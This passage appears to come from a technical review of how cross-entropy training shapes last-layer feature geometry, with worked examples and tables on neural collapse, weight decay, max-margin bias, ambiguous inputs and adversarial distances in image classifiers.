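The theorem describes the best possible parameters, not those that gradient descent finds. In the experiments of Súkeník and colleagues, deeper networks did collapse more, as the theorem predicts. But depth does not favour collapse in every model. When an unconstrained-features model has several layers after the free features, solutions whose features span fewer dimensions than a simplex frame can have a lower penalised loss than collapse does, according to work cited in *CÆNL* (2026), a paper on active learning.

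### Unequal class sizes

The symmetry argument fails when some classes have more examples than others. *Imbalance Trouble* (Thrampoulidis, Kini et al., 2022) solves the unconstrained-features model for this case in the limit of vanishing weight decay. The features of each class still collapse to one point, and each feature still has the same logit gap to every rival class, up to a common scale. But the lengths and angles are no longer equal, and the features no longer point along their class weight vectors.

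The gaps are equal only relative to their size, which grows without limit as weight decay vanishes. Differences that are small relative to the gaps are still enough to make some rivals much more probable than others, which turns the push away from w_y. The earlier argument for alignment assumed equally probable rivals, so the equal gaps do not contradict it.

The paper's formulas let us calculate the depth, for example when five of ten classes have 100 times as many examples as the other five.

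| Class | Alignment | Nearest distance divided by feature length |
|---|---|---|
| Any class, equal sizes | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Common class, unequal sizes | 0.99 | 0.73 |
| Rare class, unequal sizes | 0.81 | 0.32 |

The weight vectors of the rare classes are only 70 degrees apart, compared with 98 degrees for the common classes. The features of a rare class point mostly away from the other rare classes and lie much closer to the boundaries with the common ones. Rare-class features are also 2.9 times as long as common-class features, so in absolute terms they are 1.3 times as far from their nearest boundary. Dividing distances by feature length, as some detectors do in some form, would instead place rare-class features closer to their nearest boundary than common-class features.

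Thrampoulidis and colleagues trained ResNet-18 and VGG-13 on unbalanced versions of MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. The trained networks came consistently closer to the predicted geometry than to a simplex frame. Convergence slowed as the imbalance grew, and the features matched the prediction less well than the weight vectors did. The theory also limits the merging of rare classes that Yang and colleagues describe. With small weight decay, the weight vectors of rare classes merge completely only as the ratio of class sizes tends to infinity.

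### More classes than the feature dimension allows

A simplex frame of K vectors needs at least K−1 dimensions. Image classifiers usually have enough. Zhu and colleagues give the example of ResNets, which have 512 feature dimensions for the ten classes of CIFAR-10 and 2,048 for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. Language models usually have too few, because they treat every possible next token as a class.

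*Neural collapse in the orthoplex regime* (Alcala, Andreeva and colleagues, 2026) covers the cases from D+2 to 2D classes, where D is the feature dimension. It fixes features and weights at length 1 and takes the limit of very low temperature, which corresponds to very long features. The best arrangements have no two weight vectors less than 90 degrees apart. One example is vectors that point both ways along the coordinate axes. Every feature still equals its class's weight vector. Each feature's distance to the nearest boundary is then 0.71 times its length, only slightly less than in a simplex frame with many classes.

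Many arrangements satisfy this condition, but their losses differ at a finite temperature. With six classes in four dimensions, a tetrahedron combined with a pair of opposite vectors has the lowest loss at low temperatures, while two triangles in perpendicular planes have a lower loss at high temperatures. The distance between the nearest vectors is the same in both arrangements.

When there are more than 2D classes in a D-dimensional feature space, some weight vectors must be less than 90 degrees apart, and aligned features of a given length lie closer to their nearest boundary. In two dimensions the best arrangement is a regular polygon, and an aligned feature of length r lies r · sin(180°/K) from its nearest boundary. This is 0.31r for ten classes and 0.03r for 100. Lu and Steinerberger show that, for a fixed dimension, the best vectors spread evenly over the sphere as K grows, so each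 vector gets closer to its nearest neighbors.

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2023) derive a similar result in *A Study of Neural Collapse Phenomenon* for gradient descent on features and weights with small penalties. As the penalties vanish, the weight vectors approach an arrangement that makes the largest pairwise cosine as small as possible. They call this a Grassmannian frame, but they define that term as minimising the largest absolute cosine. For four vectors in a plane, their theorem gives a square, which keeps neighbouring classes as far apart as possible. A Grassmannian frame does not, because its vectors lie along four lines 45 degrees apart.

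### Weak weight decay and no batch normalisation

Training never quite reaches the lowest possible loss, so it also matters how closely a nearly optimal network must resemble a collapsed one. *Towards Understanding Neural Collapse* (Pan and Cao, 2023) bounds this for networks without biases and with equal class sizes, without assuming free features. Given limits on the sizes of the features and weights, it bounds how far the average cosine within a class can fall below 1, and how far the average cosine between two classes can rise above −1/(K−1). Both bounds tighten as the loss approaches its minimum under those limits, and loosen exponentially as the limits increase.

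In the three-class example, turning a feature 40 degrees towards a rival class reduces its distance to the nearest boundary by the same proportion at any length, but the effect on the loss depends on length. The turn raises the loss from 0.095 to 0.292 at length 2, but only from almost zero to 0.003 at length 10. A network with long features can therefore have near-zero loss even if those features are poorly aligned with their class weight vectors.

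Weight decay limits the weights directly, and batch normalisation lets weight decay limit the features too. Batch normalisation rescales each feature entry across a batch of examples to a learned mean and spread. If the learned means are zero, the root-mean-square feature length after this step equals the length of the vector of learned spreads, which weight decay can shrink. Pan and Cao prove that with batch normalisation just before the last layer, stronger weight decay gives a tighter guarantee of collapse. In their experiments, collapse was most pronounced in networks with both batch normalisation and strong weight decay. They present the two as sufficient conditions, and the theorem of Súkeník and colleagues shows that layer normalisation can also limit feature length.

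## How long features grow, and what stops the growth

In a simplex frame, a feature that points along its class's weight vector lies at a distance from the decision boundaries proportional to its length. How far cross-entropy training moves a familiar input from the boundaries therefore depends on how long it makes the feature, and the loss alone does not limit that length.

### Why the loss has no finite minimum

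With one-hot labels, the loss on an example is log(1 + Σ exp(−gap)), where the sum is over the wrong classes and each gap is the correct class's logit minus the wrong class's logit. Each exponential is positive, so the loss can approach zero but never reaches it at finite logits, as Beggas notes.

In a layer without biases, doubling the length of a feature doubles all its logit gaps. If the network classifies the input correctly, all the gaps are positive, so the loss falls. In the three-class example, doubling the feature of length 2 that points along its class's weight vector cuts its loss from 0.095 to 0.005. Doubling the weight vectors instead cuts the loss by the same amount. Neither change affects the prediction, but only doubling the feature moves it further from the boundaries.

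When the classifier has biases, lengthening a correctly classified feature can raise the loss, because lengthening scales only the (w_y − w_k) · z part of the gap, which may be negative. Lengthening also tends to raise the loss on misclassified inputs. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* illustrates this with a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 without weight decay. Between epochs 50 and 4,000, the norm of the last layer rose from 13.6 to 27.5. The error on validation images fell from 12.4% to 8.9%, but their average loss rose from 0.52 to 1.18, because the network became more confident in its remaining mistakes.

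With noisy labels, the loss can reach its minimum at a finite logit gap, as *Muon in Associative Memory Learning* (2026) shows for a linear model that recalls stored associations. If identical inputs carry different labels, the loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities match the label frequencies. With ten classes, 90% correct labels and the errors spread evenly over the other nine classes, this happens when the correct class's logit exceeds each of the others by log 81, or about 4.4. This limit applies only when the network cannot distinguish the inputs, because otherwise it can memorise each mislabelled image and keep widening its gaps indefinitely.

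Raw distances can grow without changing any predictions, so comparing networks requires a measure that doesn't depend on scale. One option is to divide the distance by the feature's length, which in a layer without biases gives the cosine of the angle between z and w_y − w_k.

### The balance with weight decay

Suppose that the K weight vectors form a simplex frame and have length ω, and that each class has one feature of length r along its weight vector. With s = rω, every logit gap is sK/(K−1). Now add a penalty of (λ/2)(r² + ω²) per class. For a given s, this penalty is smallest when r and ω are equal, and it then comes to λs. It remains to choose the s that minimises

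log(1 + (K−1) exp(−sK/(K−1))) + λs

As s grows, the first term falls at the rate (1 − p)K/(K−1), where p is the probability of the correct class, and the second rises at the rate λ. The two balance when

1 − p = λ(K−1)/K

which gives s = ((K−1)/K) · log(K/λ − K + 1). The table shows the result for ten classes.

| Penalty λ | Probability of the correct class | s | Distance to each boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
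| 0.1 | 0.910 | 4.1 | 1.50 |
| 0.01 | 0.991 | 6.2 | 1.86 |
| 0.001 | 0.9991 | 8.3 | 2.15 |
| 0.0001 | 0.99991 | 10.4 | 2.40 |

Each tenfold cut in λ adds about 2.1 to s, so s grows only with the logarithm of 1/λ. The features' distance from the boundaries grows more slowly, as the square root of s, because the features and the weights share the growth in s. Cutting λ by a factor of 1,000 moves the features only 60% further from the boundaries. If λ is 1 or more, the minimum is at s = 0 and every feature shrinks to the origin.

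The distances in the table are also calculated for equal penalties on features and weights. If the penalty on the weights were 100 times stronger and the penalty on the features 100 times weaker, s and p would not change. But the features would be ten times as long and the weight vectors one-tenth as long, so the distances would be ten times as large. Weight decay therefore limits the logit gaps but does not make raw distances comparable across networks.

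The optimiser also affects where growth stops. AdamW divides each gradient entry by a running estimate of its size plus a small constant ε, so its steps stay about the same size as the gradient shrinks, until the gradient falls to around ε. *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen, 2026) shows that when weight decay balances these steps, the log-odds of the correct class, log(p/(1 − p)), should stop growing near log(1/ε). This is 18.4 at the common setting of ε = 10⁻⁸, whereas the balance in the table gives log-odds of 4.7 for λ = 0.01.

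Barron and colleagues tested the prediction by training a small transformer on addition modulo 31, with a corrected loss function that avoids rounding errors. For ε = 10⁻⁸, 10⁻¹² and 10⁻¹⁶, the final log-odds were 17.9, 27.4 and 36.8, and the predicted values, log(1/ε), were 18.4, 27.6 and 36.8. They set weight decay to 1, a value of λ at which the simple penalised loss above would shrink every feature to zero. In a similar experiment without weight decay, the log-odds kept rising past log(1/ε).

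### Which margin late training maximises

Without weight decay, the weights grow without bound, but their direction can still converge. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* proves that when gradient descent trains a linear layer on fixed, linearly separable features, the weights after t steps are approximately ŵ log t, where ŵ is the max-margin solution described in the previous section.

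Growth is logarithmic because the push on the weights weakens as the gap g widens. Once g is large, each step widens it by an amount proportional to exp(−g), so exp(g) grows at a roughly constant rate and g grows like log t. An example with a gap of 5 pushes about 148 times as hard as one with a gap of 10, so the examples with the smallest gaps come to determine where the boundary lies.

The loss falls like 1/t, where t is the number of training steps, but the gap between the current margin and the best possible one falls only like 1/log t. Halving that gap therefore requires squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million. The result also depends on the optimiser, since in a two-dimensional example in the same paper, Adam converged to a different direction from gradient descent.

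With K > 2 classes, the max-margin solution in the theorem maximises the smallest logit gap relative to the norm of the whole last layer. The distance from a feature to a boundary is instead the logit gap divided by |w_y − w_k| for the two classes involved. The weight vectors sum to zero in the max-margin solution, so the squares of these differences, added over all pairs of classes, equal K times the layer's squared norm. Max-margin training therefore limits the differences on average, but one pair of classes can still have a large difference and a boundary close to its features.

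*Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Lyu and Li, 2019) extends the theory to deep networks in which every layer trains. A network is homogeneous of order L if multiplying all its parameters by c multiplies its logits by c^L. Fully connected and convolutional networks without biases have this property if they use ReLU activations, which set negative values to zero, and L is then the number of layers. The normalised margin is the smallest logit gap on the training set divided by the L-th power of the norm of all the parameters.

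Lyu and Li prove that once the training loss is low enough to guarantee that every training example is classified correctly, a smoothed version of the normalised margin never decreases. The parameters approach a direction that satisfies the first-order conditions for maximising the margin, though that direction may not maximise it. The norm of the parameters grows only like (log t)^(1/L). In an experiment on MNIST, the normalised margin was about 0.00018 after 10,000 epochs at a constant learning rate. Raising the learning rate as the loss fell brought it to about 0.0012 in the same number of epochs.

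This normalised margin depends on all the parameters together, so it does not determine how far a feature lies from the last layer's boundaries. If a network shortens its last-layer weights and lengthens its features to compensate, the normalised margin changes only through the total size of the parameters. Lyu and Li show that, in fully connected ReLU networks, it gives a lower bound on a different distance, the smallest change to an image that alters the prediction.

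The theory applies more directly to feature space when the features are free variables. *An Unconstrained Layer-Peeled Perspective on Neural Collapse* (2021) shows that in this setting, without weight decay, neural collapse is a max-margin solution, and that gradient descent with infinitely small steps can converge in direction only to solutions that meet the max-margin conditions. Descent makes the features and weights grow together. In a layer without biases, half the squared length of a feature grows at the rate Σ p_k g_k, where g_k is the gap to rival k. The example's effect on the weight vectors increases half their total squared length at the same rate. Because the features and weights share the growth, training can favour aligned features even without a penalty on size.

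Real training may stop far from this limit. In *Distribution of Classification Margins* (2021), Banburski, De La Torre and colleagues trained a five-layer network on CIFAR-10 and measured each image's margin as its logit gap divided by the product of the layer norms. Complete collapse would give every training image the same margin, but the margins still varied widely after 200 epochs. They became more equal over time only with both weight decay and batch normalisation.

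### When a trained bias produces small margins

Nar, Ocal and colleagues (2019), in *Cross-Entropy Loss and Low-Rank Features Have Responsibility for Adversarial Examples*, argue that cross-entropy can leave features very close to the boundary. They consider a two-class linear layer with a weight vector w and a bias b, trained by gradient descent on fixed features. Suppose that all the features have the same coordinate Δ_k along each of several perpendicular directions, so that they lie in a flat subspace. Then the distance from the boundary to the nearest feature is at most

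1 / √(1/γ² + B² Σ Δ_k²)

where γ is the largest distance that any boundary could achieve and B is the trained bias, after rescaling the weights so that the closest scores from opposite classes differ by 2. If the subspace lies far from the origin and the bias is not zero, this can be much smaller than γ.

The result does not contradict the max-margin theorem, which assumes a layer without a bias. A trained bias acts as one more weight, attached to an input that always equals 1. Gradient descent therefore tends to minimize |w|² + b², whereas the boundary furthest from the features minimizes only |w|². *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* also notes this difference.

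For example, suppose class 1 has a single feature at (11, 1) and class 2 has a single feature at (9, 1). The best boundary is the vertical line halfway between them, at a distance of 1 from each.

| Training | Boundary, for a feature (x₁, x₂) | Distance to each feature |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible | x₁ = 10 | 1.00 |
| Weights and bias | x₁ − 5x₂ = 5 | 0.20 |
| Weights only | x₁ − 10x₂ = 0 | 0.10 |
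| Weights and bias, after subtracting the mean feature | x₁ = 10 | 1.00 |

To separate the two features, the layer has to subtract 10 from the first coordinate. The bias can supply this, and so can the second coordinate, since it equals 1 for both features. Minimizing |w|² + b² splits the 10 equally between the bias and the weight on the second coordinate. The resulting weight of −5 tilts the boundary until it is only 0.20 from the features, which is exactly the theorem's bound. Subtracting the mean feature removes the need for a threshold, so the boundary becomes vertical again.

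Low-dimensional features therefore produce a small margin only if their subspace misses the origin and the trained layer needs a bias. Nar and colleagues measured the dimension in a four-layer convolutional network trained on two classes of CIFAR-10. With momentum, the features had rank 2. With Adam or batch normalisation, the first 20 of 84 principal components captured almost all the variance. These measurements support the assumption of low dimension but do not show how far the subspace lies from the origin or how large the bias is. When classes are the same size and features collapse to a simplex frame, the biases are equal. With two classes, only the difference between the biases matters, and here it is zero, so the theorem gives no reason to expect a small margin.

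Nar and colleagues propose training on the differences between features of opposite classes, which removes the bias from the loss, so one can set the threshold afterwards. In the example, the only difference is (2, 0), so the weights point in the best direction. They prove that this finds the widest margin for linear layers. But in deep networks, the same loss failed to produce a large margin between images and the boundary, partly because it doesn't limit how much the earlier layers stretch small changes to an image. They therefore switched to a squared loss on the differences for their image experiments.

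### Late training that mostly scales the logits

In *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) trained small networks on arithmetic modulo 113, a task known for grokking, in which accuracy on unseen examples jumps long after training accuracy reaches 100%. Without weight decay, once the networks fit all their training data, the updates lined up with the current weights, with a cosine similarity of up to 0.9 in the output layers. An update exactly in the direction of the weights increases their norm without changing their direction. In a homogeneous network, this multiplies every logit by the same factor, which lowers the loss without changing any prediction.

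The effect on distance depends on which layers grow. In a three-layer network without biases, doubling every weight multiplies the logits by eight and the features, and so all raw distances, by four, while doubling only the last layer leaves the features unchanged. Since the alignment was strongest in the output layers, part of the late drop in loss probably happened without any increase in distance.

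Prieto and colleagues also removed the part of each update that points along the weights. A small transformer trained this way on subtraction modulo 113 reached 100% accuracy on unseen examples within 400 steps, without weight decay. Scaling the logits was therefore not needed to learn the general rule, and larger logits may delay learning it.

Truong (2026), in *What Does the Weight Norm Control in Grokking?*, tested the delay in generalisation by holding a small network's weight norm fixed while training it on modular addition. Raising the fixed norm by 15% made the network take 3.4 times as long to generalise. Keeping the larger norm but dividing the logits by a constant to restore their original scale removed 83% of the extra delay for one modulus and 89% for another. This is consistent with the cross-entropy gradient shrinking as the logits grow. With squared error, which sets a target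 value for each logit, the logit scale stayed near one, and this explanation did not apply.

Rounding also affects feature growth. In 32-bit precision, once the log-odds of the correct class exceed about 16.6, standard software rounds that class's gradient to exactly zero, while the gradients of the wrong classes remain positive. *Grokking or Glitching?* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) proves that, if the features have roughly collapsed, this rounding makes the mean weight vector and the mean feature drift in opposite directions. Each drift strengthens the other, and both means grow exponentially instead of logarithmically.

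Features can grow longer without moving away from a boundary. In the three-class example, adding to every feature a vector of length 10 that is perpendicular to the plane of the weight vectors doesn't change any logits. The feature of length 2 is still 1.73 from the boundaries, but its length is now 10.2, so its distance divided by its length falls from 0.87 to 0.17. Liu and Qin's detector instead divides by the feature's distance from the mean training feature, which removes the shared component and gives 0.87 again if the classes are balanced.

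Liu and colleagues observed the drift in VGG11 on CIFAR-10 without weight decay. After a million steps, about half the training examples had a loss of exactly zero, and the mean feature and the logits were growing rapidly. Subtracting the mean weight vector, or applying batch normalisation just before the last layer, slowed the growth considerably. In a language model with 110 million parameters, rounding instead limited the logits, which averaged 183 after 100,000 steps when the loss used 32-bit precision and 498 when it used 64-bit precision. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to the very unequal frequencies of words, which create a large mean weight vector even without rounding errors.

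Most of this evidence on late training comes from small networks trained long after they fit their data, often without weight decay. Barron and colleagues note that the extreme log-odds in their experiments are uncommon in standard large-scale training.

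## In-distribution inputs that stay close to a boundary

The arguments for alignment and feature growth apply to training examples with one label each, and they concern distances between features. An in-distribution input can still lie close to a boundary if its class is uncertain, if the network was not trained on it, or if a tiny change to its pixels moves its feature a long way.

### Ambiguous inputs

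A loss is a proper scoring rule, or proper loss, if its expected value is lowest when the predicted probability equals the true one. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, give cross-entropy as a standard example. Suppose an input belongs to class 1 with probability q and to class 2 otherwise, and the network gives class 1 the probability p. The average loss over the possible labels is

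−q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p)

As the logit gap between class 1 and class 2 increases, the average loss changes at the rate p − q, so it falls while p is below q and rises once p is above q. The loss is therefore lowest when the gap is log(q/(1 − q)). This gap is zero for an input whose labels are evenly split between the two classes, so with unlimited data, cross-entropy places such an input on the boundary.

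For example, an input might be class 1 with probability 60% and class 2 with probability 40%. In this example, the two weight vectors have length 1 and point in opposite directions, so the distance to the boundary is half the logit gap. If the input occurs once in the training set, it has one label, and each gradient descent step widens the gap in favour of that label. In the table, this growth stops at a gap of 5.

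| Labels in the training set | Probability of class 1 | Distance to the boundary | Training loss | Average loss on new labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One, for class 1 | 0.993 | 2.50 | 0.007 | 2.01 |
| One, for class 2 | 0.007 | 2.50 | 0.007 | 3.01 |
| 600 for class 1, 400 for class 2 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

With a single label, the feature ends up far from the boundary, and in 40% of cases it ends up on the less probable side. With a thousand labels, the opposing pushes cancel at a distance of 0.20 from the boundary. The outward push on an ambiguous input therefore comes from fitting its particular label exactly. If the input occurs twice, the two labels agree 52% of the time, and in those cases the gap again grows without limit. If it occurs ten times, all the labels agree only 0.6% of the time.

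An ambiguous input can lie close to one boundary and far from the others. In the three-class example, suppose an input is never class 3. Training can then widen its gap to class 3 indefinitely, even with unlimited data. A feature of length 10 that splits its probability 60/40 between classes 1 and 2 lies 0.23 from the boundary between them, but its average distance to class 1's two boundaries is about 4.5. That is larger than the 3.46 average for an unambiguous feature of length 4 that points along its class's weight vector.

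Photographs rarely repeat exactly, so a network that can tell similar ones apart can still fit each one's label separately. Text repeats more often, and the same context can be followed by many different words. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) therefore treats the target for each context as a soft label, meaning a distribution over next words. The features of contexts and the weight vectors of words then reflect which words follow which contexts, and they need not form a simplex frame.

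The guarantee for a proper loss applies to the best of all possible predictors, which a restricted family may not contain. Błasiok and colleagues illustrate this with logistic regression on a single number x. One class is spread evenly between −3 and 1 and the other between −1 and 3, so every input between −1 and 1 is equally likely to belong to either class. Logistic regression has to fit one smooth curve to the whole range, and its best fit gives the second class a probability of about 0.81 at x = 1, the edge of the overlap, where the true probability is 0.5. Only x = 0 lies on the fitted boundary. A deep network could avoid this error by mapping all the ambiguous inputs to the same feature.

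Błasiok and colleagues use the gap between training and test loss to explain a change in calibration, the match between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies. Earlier image classifiers fitted small datasets exactly, which lowered the training loss much more than the test loss, and they were poorly calibrated. Newer models train on so much data that the two losses are nearly equal, and they are often well calibrated. If this explanation is right, ambiguous inputs should lie closer to the boundaries in the newer models.

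Training length also affects how close ambiguous inputs stay to the boundary. Ji, Li and Telgarsky (2021), in *Early-stopped neural networks are consistent*, prove that gradient descent on a shallow network can approximate the true class probabilities as closely as desired if training stops early enough. They also prove that classifiers of a single variable that fit their training labels locally can't reach the best possible error, however much data they have, but they do not show that early stopping is necessary. *Gradient Descent with Early Stopping is Provably Robust to Label Noise* (2019) shows that while the parameters stay near their starting values, gradient descent fits the correct labels and essentially ignores corrupted ones. The parameters must move much further to fit the corrupted labels too. The push that carries ambiguous inputs away from the boundary is therefore strongest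 late in training, in the same phase that produces neural collapse.

### Held-out inputs

Neural collapse describes the features of training inputs. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran, 2022) defines two versions of test collapse, which concerns the features of new inputs. In the weak version, the feature of every new input converges to one of K points, which may belong to the wrong class. In the strong version, it converges to the point of the input's most probable class.

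Strong test collapse is not feasible, because its definition applies to training sets of any size. Even a network trained on ten images would have to map every new image to the right point, and would then classify as well as any classifier could. Weak test collapse is possible in principle, since added layers could replace each feature with a code for the predicted class, leaving only K distinct features. But Hui and colleagues consider it unlikely in standard networks, which would have to map a continuous range of images to K points.

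They trained ResNet, DenseNet and VGG networks on five image datasets for 80,000 steps, until the training error was zero and the training loss was close to zero. Like Papyan and colleagues, they measured collapse by the spread within classes relative to the spread between class means. This ratio became much smaller on training images than on test images, where it did not become negligible in any setting. For some networks on CIFAR-10, SVHN and STL-10, it stayed clearly above zero even on training images.

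A large ratio does not by itself show that test features lie near a boundary, because a misclassified image's feature can land in the middle of the wrong cluster, far from both its class mean and any boundary. To allow for this, Hui and colleagues also measured the spread of test features around the nearest of K cluster centres. In a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, this spread was smaller than the spread around the class means but did not vanish. Many test features therefore lie away from the cluster centres, though some may be displaced in directions that bring them no closer to a boundary.

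When Hui and colleagues increased the CIFAR-10 training set from 12,500 to 50,000 images, test features became more concentrated while training features became less so. They expect training features to collapse for every dataset size if training continues forever, so the trend in training features reflects the finite length of training. They also warn against treating the concentration of test features as a cause of better accuracy, since any network that makes fewer errors will tend to have less scattered test features.

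Later theory gives conditions under which the difference between training and new inputs shrinks. *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence* (2025) bounds the difference between within-class spread over the whole distribution and in the training sample. The bound shrinks with the square root of the number of examples per class, so halving it takes four times as many. *Neural Collapse Beyond the Unconstrained Features Model* (2025) assumes that a linear rule can separate the classes with a margin, which excludes ambiguous inputs. Under that assumption, it proves that training yields both approximate collapse and a test error that approaches zero as the dataset grows.

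Ordinary training may also stop before even the training features collapse. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) tracked the spread within classes for a ResNet-50 on two image datasets and a BERT model on two text datasets. The spread on training data fell in the first few epochs, then stayed roughly constant and within a factor of ten of the spread on held-out data. *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* (2026) found almost complete collapse on MNIST, where the spread within a class was about 0.00075 times the length of the class mean. It did not find full collapse in large-scale training, and attributes the remaining spread partly to strong data augmentation, which adds variation within each class by randomly altering the training images.

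Training on wrong labels makes the features of unseen images spread out more. To fit a wrong label, a network must move an image's feature away from those of similar images and into the wrong class's region. In *Memorization-Dilation*, Nguyen, Levie and colleagues (2022) trained networks with nine hidden layers on pairs of classes from four image datasets after corrupting between 2.5% and 40% of the labels. The further the networks moved the features of mislabeled training images, the more the features of test images spread out. The relationship was approximately linear until the displacement became large.

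### The spread of margins across training images

Even in a network that fits all its training labels, some training images stay much closer to a boundary than others. In the five-layer network that Banburski and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, a few of the 50,000 training images had very small margins and a similar number had very large ones, with a flatter range in between. These margins are normalised logit gaps, which rank images by how decisively the network classifies them but do not measure distances in feature space.

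Banburski and colleagues compared this network, trained on true labels, with one trained on random labels. They sorted each network's margins by size, and the random-label network had the smaller margin at every rank. They also took the 100 smallest margins in each network and divided their range into ten equal intervals. The lowest interval contained 14 images for the random labels and one for the true labels. Both networks fit every training label, so fitting the labels does not determine how many images remain near a boundary.

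The images with the smallest margins also differ from one training run to the next. Banburski and colleagues trained two networks to distinguish cars from birds, starting from different random weights drawn from the same distribution. At the end of training, the two networks shared only about 60% of their 200 smallest-margin images. Within a single run, only 40% of the final 200 were already among the smallest when the network first classified every training image correctly. Whether an image has a small margin therefore depends on the training run and the stage of training, and is not a fixed property of the image like blur or ambiguity.

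These images affect the boundary's position more than the rest do. Once the network had separated the classes, Banburski and colleagues continued training on only the 200 images with the smallest margins. In the best setting, test accuracy fell by just 0.18 percentage points. This agrees with the theory of late training, in which the examples with the smallest margins contribute almost all of the gradient.

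### Distance in pixels

The distance from an image to a boundary can also mean the size of the smallest pixel change that alters the prediction. In *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, Mickisch, Assion and colleagues (2020) trained convolutional and dense networks on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, and estimated this distance for 1,000 randomly chosen images at every epoch. They used DeepFool, which treats the network as linear around the current image, steps to the nearest boundary of that linear approximation, and repeats until the prediction changes. The estimate is an upper bound, because a smaller change may exist.

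The average distance to the boundary jumped after the first epoch and then fell, steeply at first and more slowly later. Over the same period, the networks became more accurate on both training and test images. Training and test images were about equally far from the boundary, whereas feature collapse differed greatly between them. Mickisch and colleagues report the same pattern for all three datasets, but they plot only MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and leave the CIFAR-10 results to a later version.

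Misclassified images lay much closer to the boundary than correctly classified ones and moved closer still during training. Mickisch and colleagues suggest that cross-entropy pulls the boundary towards each misclassified image until the boundary passes it. The image is then classified correctly but lies close to the boundary, which lowers the average distance for correct images. They note that this can't explain the whole decline, because the distances of correct images fell more generally.

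They then repeated the MNIST and Fashion-MNIST experiments with adversarial training, replacing half the images in each batch with copies whose pixels had been changed slightly by an attack to raise the loss. On Fashion-MNIST, the average distance to the boundary stayed high after the first epoch and declined only a little. On MNIST, it rose slightly and ended at nearly twice its value under standard training. The architectures and loss function were the same as before, so neither a lack of capacity nor cross-entropy alone forces images towards the boundary.

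The increase that Papyan and colleagues found with DeepFool came after the training error reached zero, whereas Mickisch and colleagues focused on the first 40 epochs, before their Fashion-MNIST network reached its best accuracy. The two studies therefore mostly cover different phases, but they may still disagree about later training, because Mickisch and colleagues say the decline continued when they trained for longer.

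### How features move away while pixels move closer

Near an image x, the logit gap is approximately linear in the pixels, so the distance in pixels to the boundary with class j is roughly

pixel distance ≈ (s_y − s_j) / |∇(s_y − s_j)|

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the pixels. Let A be the matrix of derivatives of the feature with respect to the pixels, and let u be the vector w_y − w_j divided by its length. By the chain rule, the gradient is Aᵀ(w_y − w_j), so the formula becomes

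pixel distance ≈ d_j / |Aᵀu|

The numerator is the distance to the boundary in feature space. The denominator, called the stretch here, is how far the feature moves towards the boundary per unit of the most effective pixel change. If training doubles the distance in feature space from 1.73 to 3.46 but raises the stretch from 2 to 8, the pixel distance halves from 0.87 to 0.43. A smaller pixel change can then push the image out of its class region, even though its feature is farther from the boundary.

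Cross-entropy depends on the gap between class logits, but not on the stretch, which is how far features move when pixels change. A network can widen the gap by amplifying faint pixel patterns that distinguish the training classes, but this also increases the stretch. Scaling up every feature multiplies the stretch and the feature-space distance to the boundary by the same factor, so the pixel distance stays the same. The growth in feature length that cross-entropy encourages therefore need not make predictions more stable when the image changes.

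Zavatone-Veth, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Neural networks learn to magnify areas near decision boundaries*, measured a related quantity, the factor by which a network enlarges a small patch of input space when it maps the patch to features. They used networks with a single hidden layer on MNIST and a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10 that reached 92% test accuracy. They measured the factor along paths from one image to another, made by blending the two images' pixels. Before training, the factor varied without a clear pattern. After training, it was largest near the middle of the path, where the prediction changed, and smaller near the original images. In the ResNet, this difference increased with depth.

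The networks also enlarged areas near misplaced boundaries, but not the areas between three correctly classified images of the same class. On MNIST, the enlargement factor was larger on average for generated, ambiguous digits than for ordinary test digits. A feature may therefore move slowly as the image starts to change, then faster as it nears a boundary. If so, the linear formula would overestimate the pixel distance to the boundary, because it uses the stretch at the original image. DeepFool partly corrects for this by recalculating the gradient after each step.

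The enlargement factor combines the stretch in all directions, but the pixel distance depends only on the stretch towards a boundary. Zavatone-Veth and colleagues looked at only a few lines and planes through image space, and the blended photographs along them do not look like real ones. Their results support the idea that training concentrates the movement of features near boundaries, but do not show how close real images are to a boundary. The results also leave open whether the enlargement helps a network generalise or makes it too sensitive to small changes.

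### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to change a network's prediction. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) took 100 correctly classified CIFAR-10 test images and searched for the shortest change to each that altered the prediction, then for the shortest one perpendicular to it, and so on for up to 50 directions. The table shows the accuracy remaining when the attacker may move each image a given distance along the first or the tenth direction. Each pixel value runs from 0 to 1.

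| Length of the change | Standard training, 1st direction | Standard training, 10th direction | Adversarial training, 1st direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.25% | 95.25% | 90.83% |
| 0.1 | 51.43% | 83.82% | 86.29% |
| 0.25 | 1.91% | 10.48% | 79.93% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 65.4% |

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so a change of length 0.25 spread evenly across them alters each by only about 0.0045, or roughly one of the 255 brightness steps in a digital image. The boundary is close in many directions. Paiton and colleagues found that the distance to it grew slowly and smoothly as they added directions, and that the training method affected this distance much more than the architecture or the test accuracy did.

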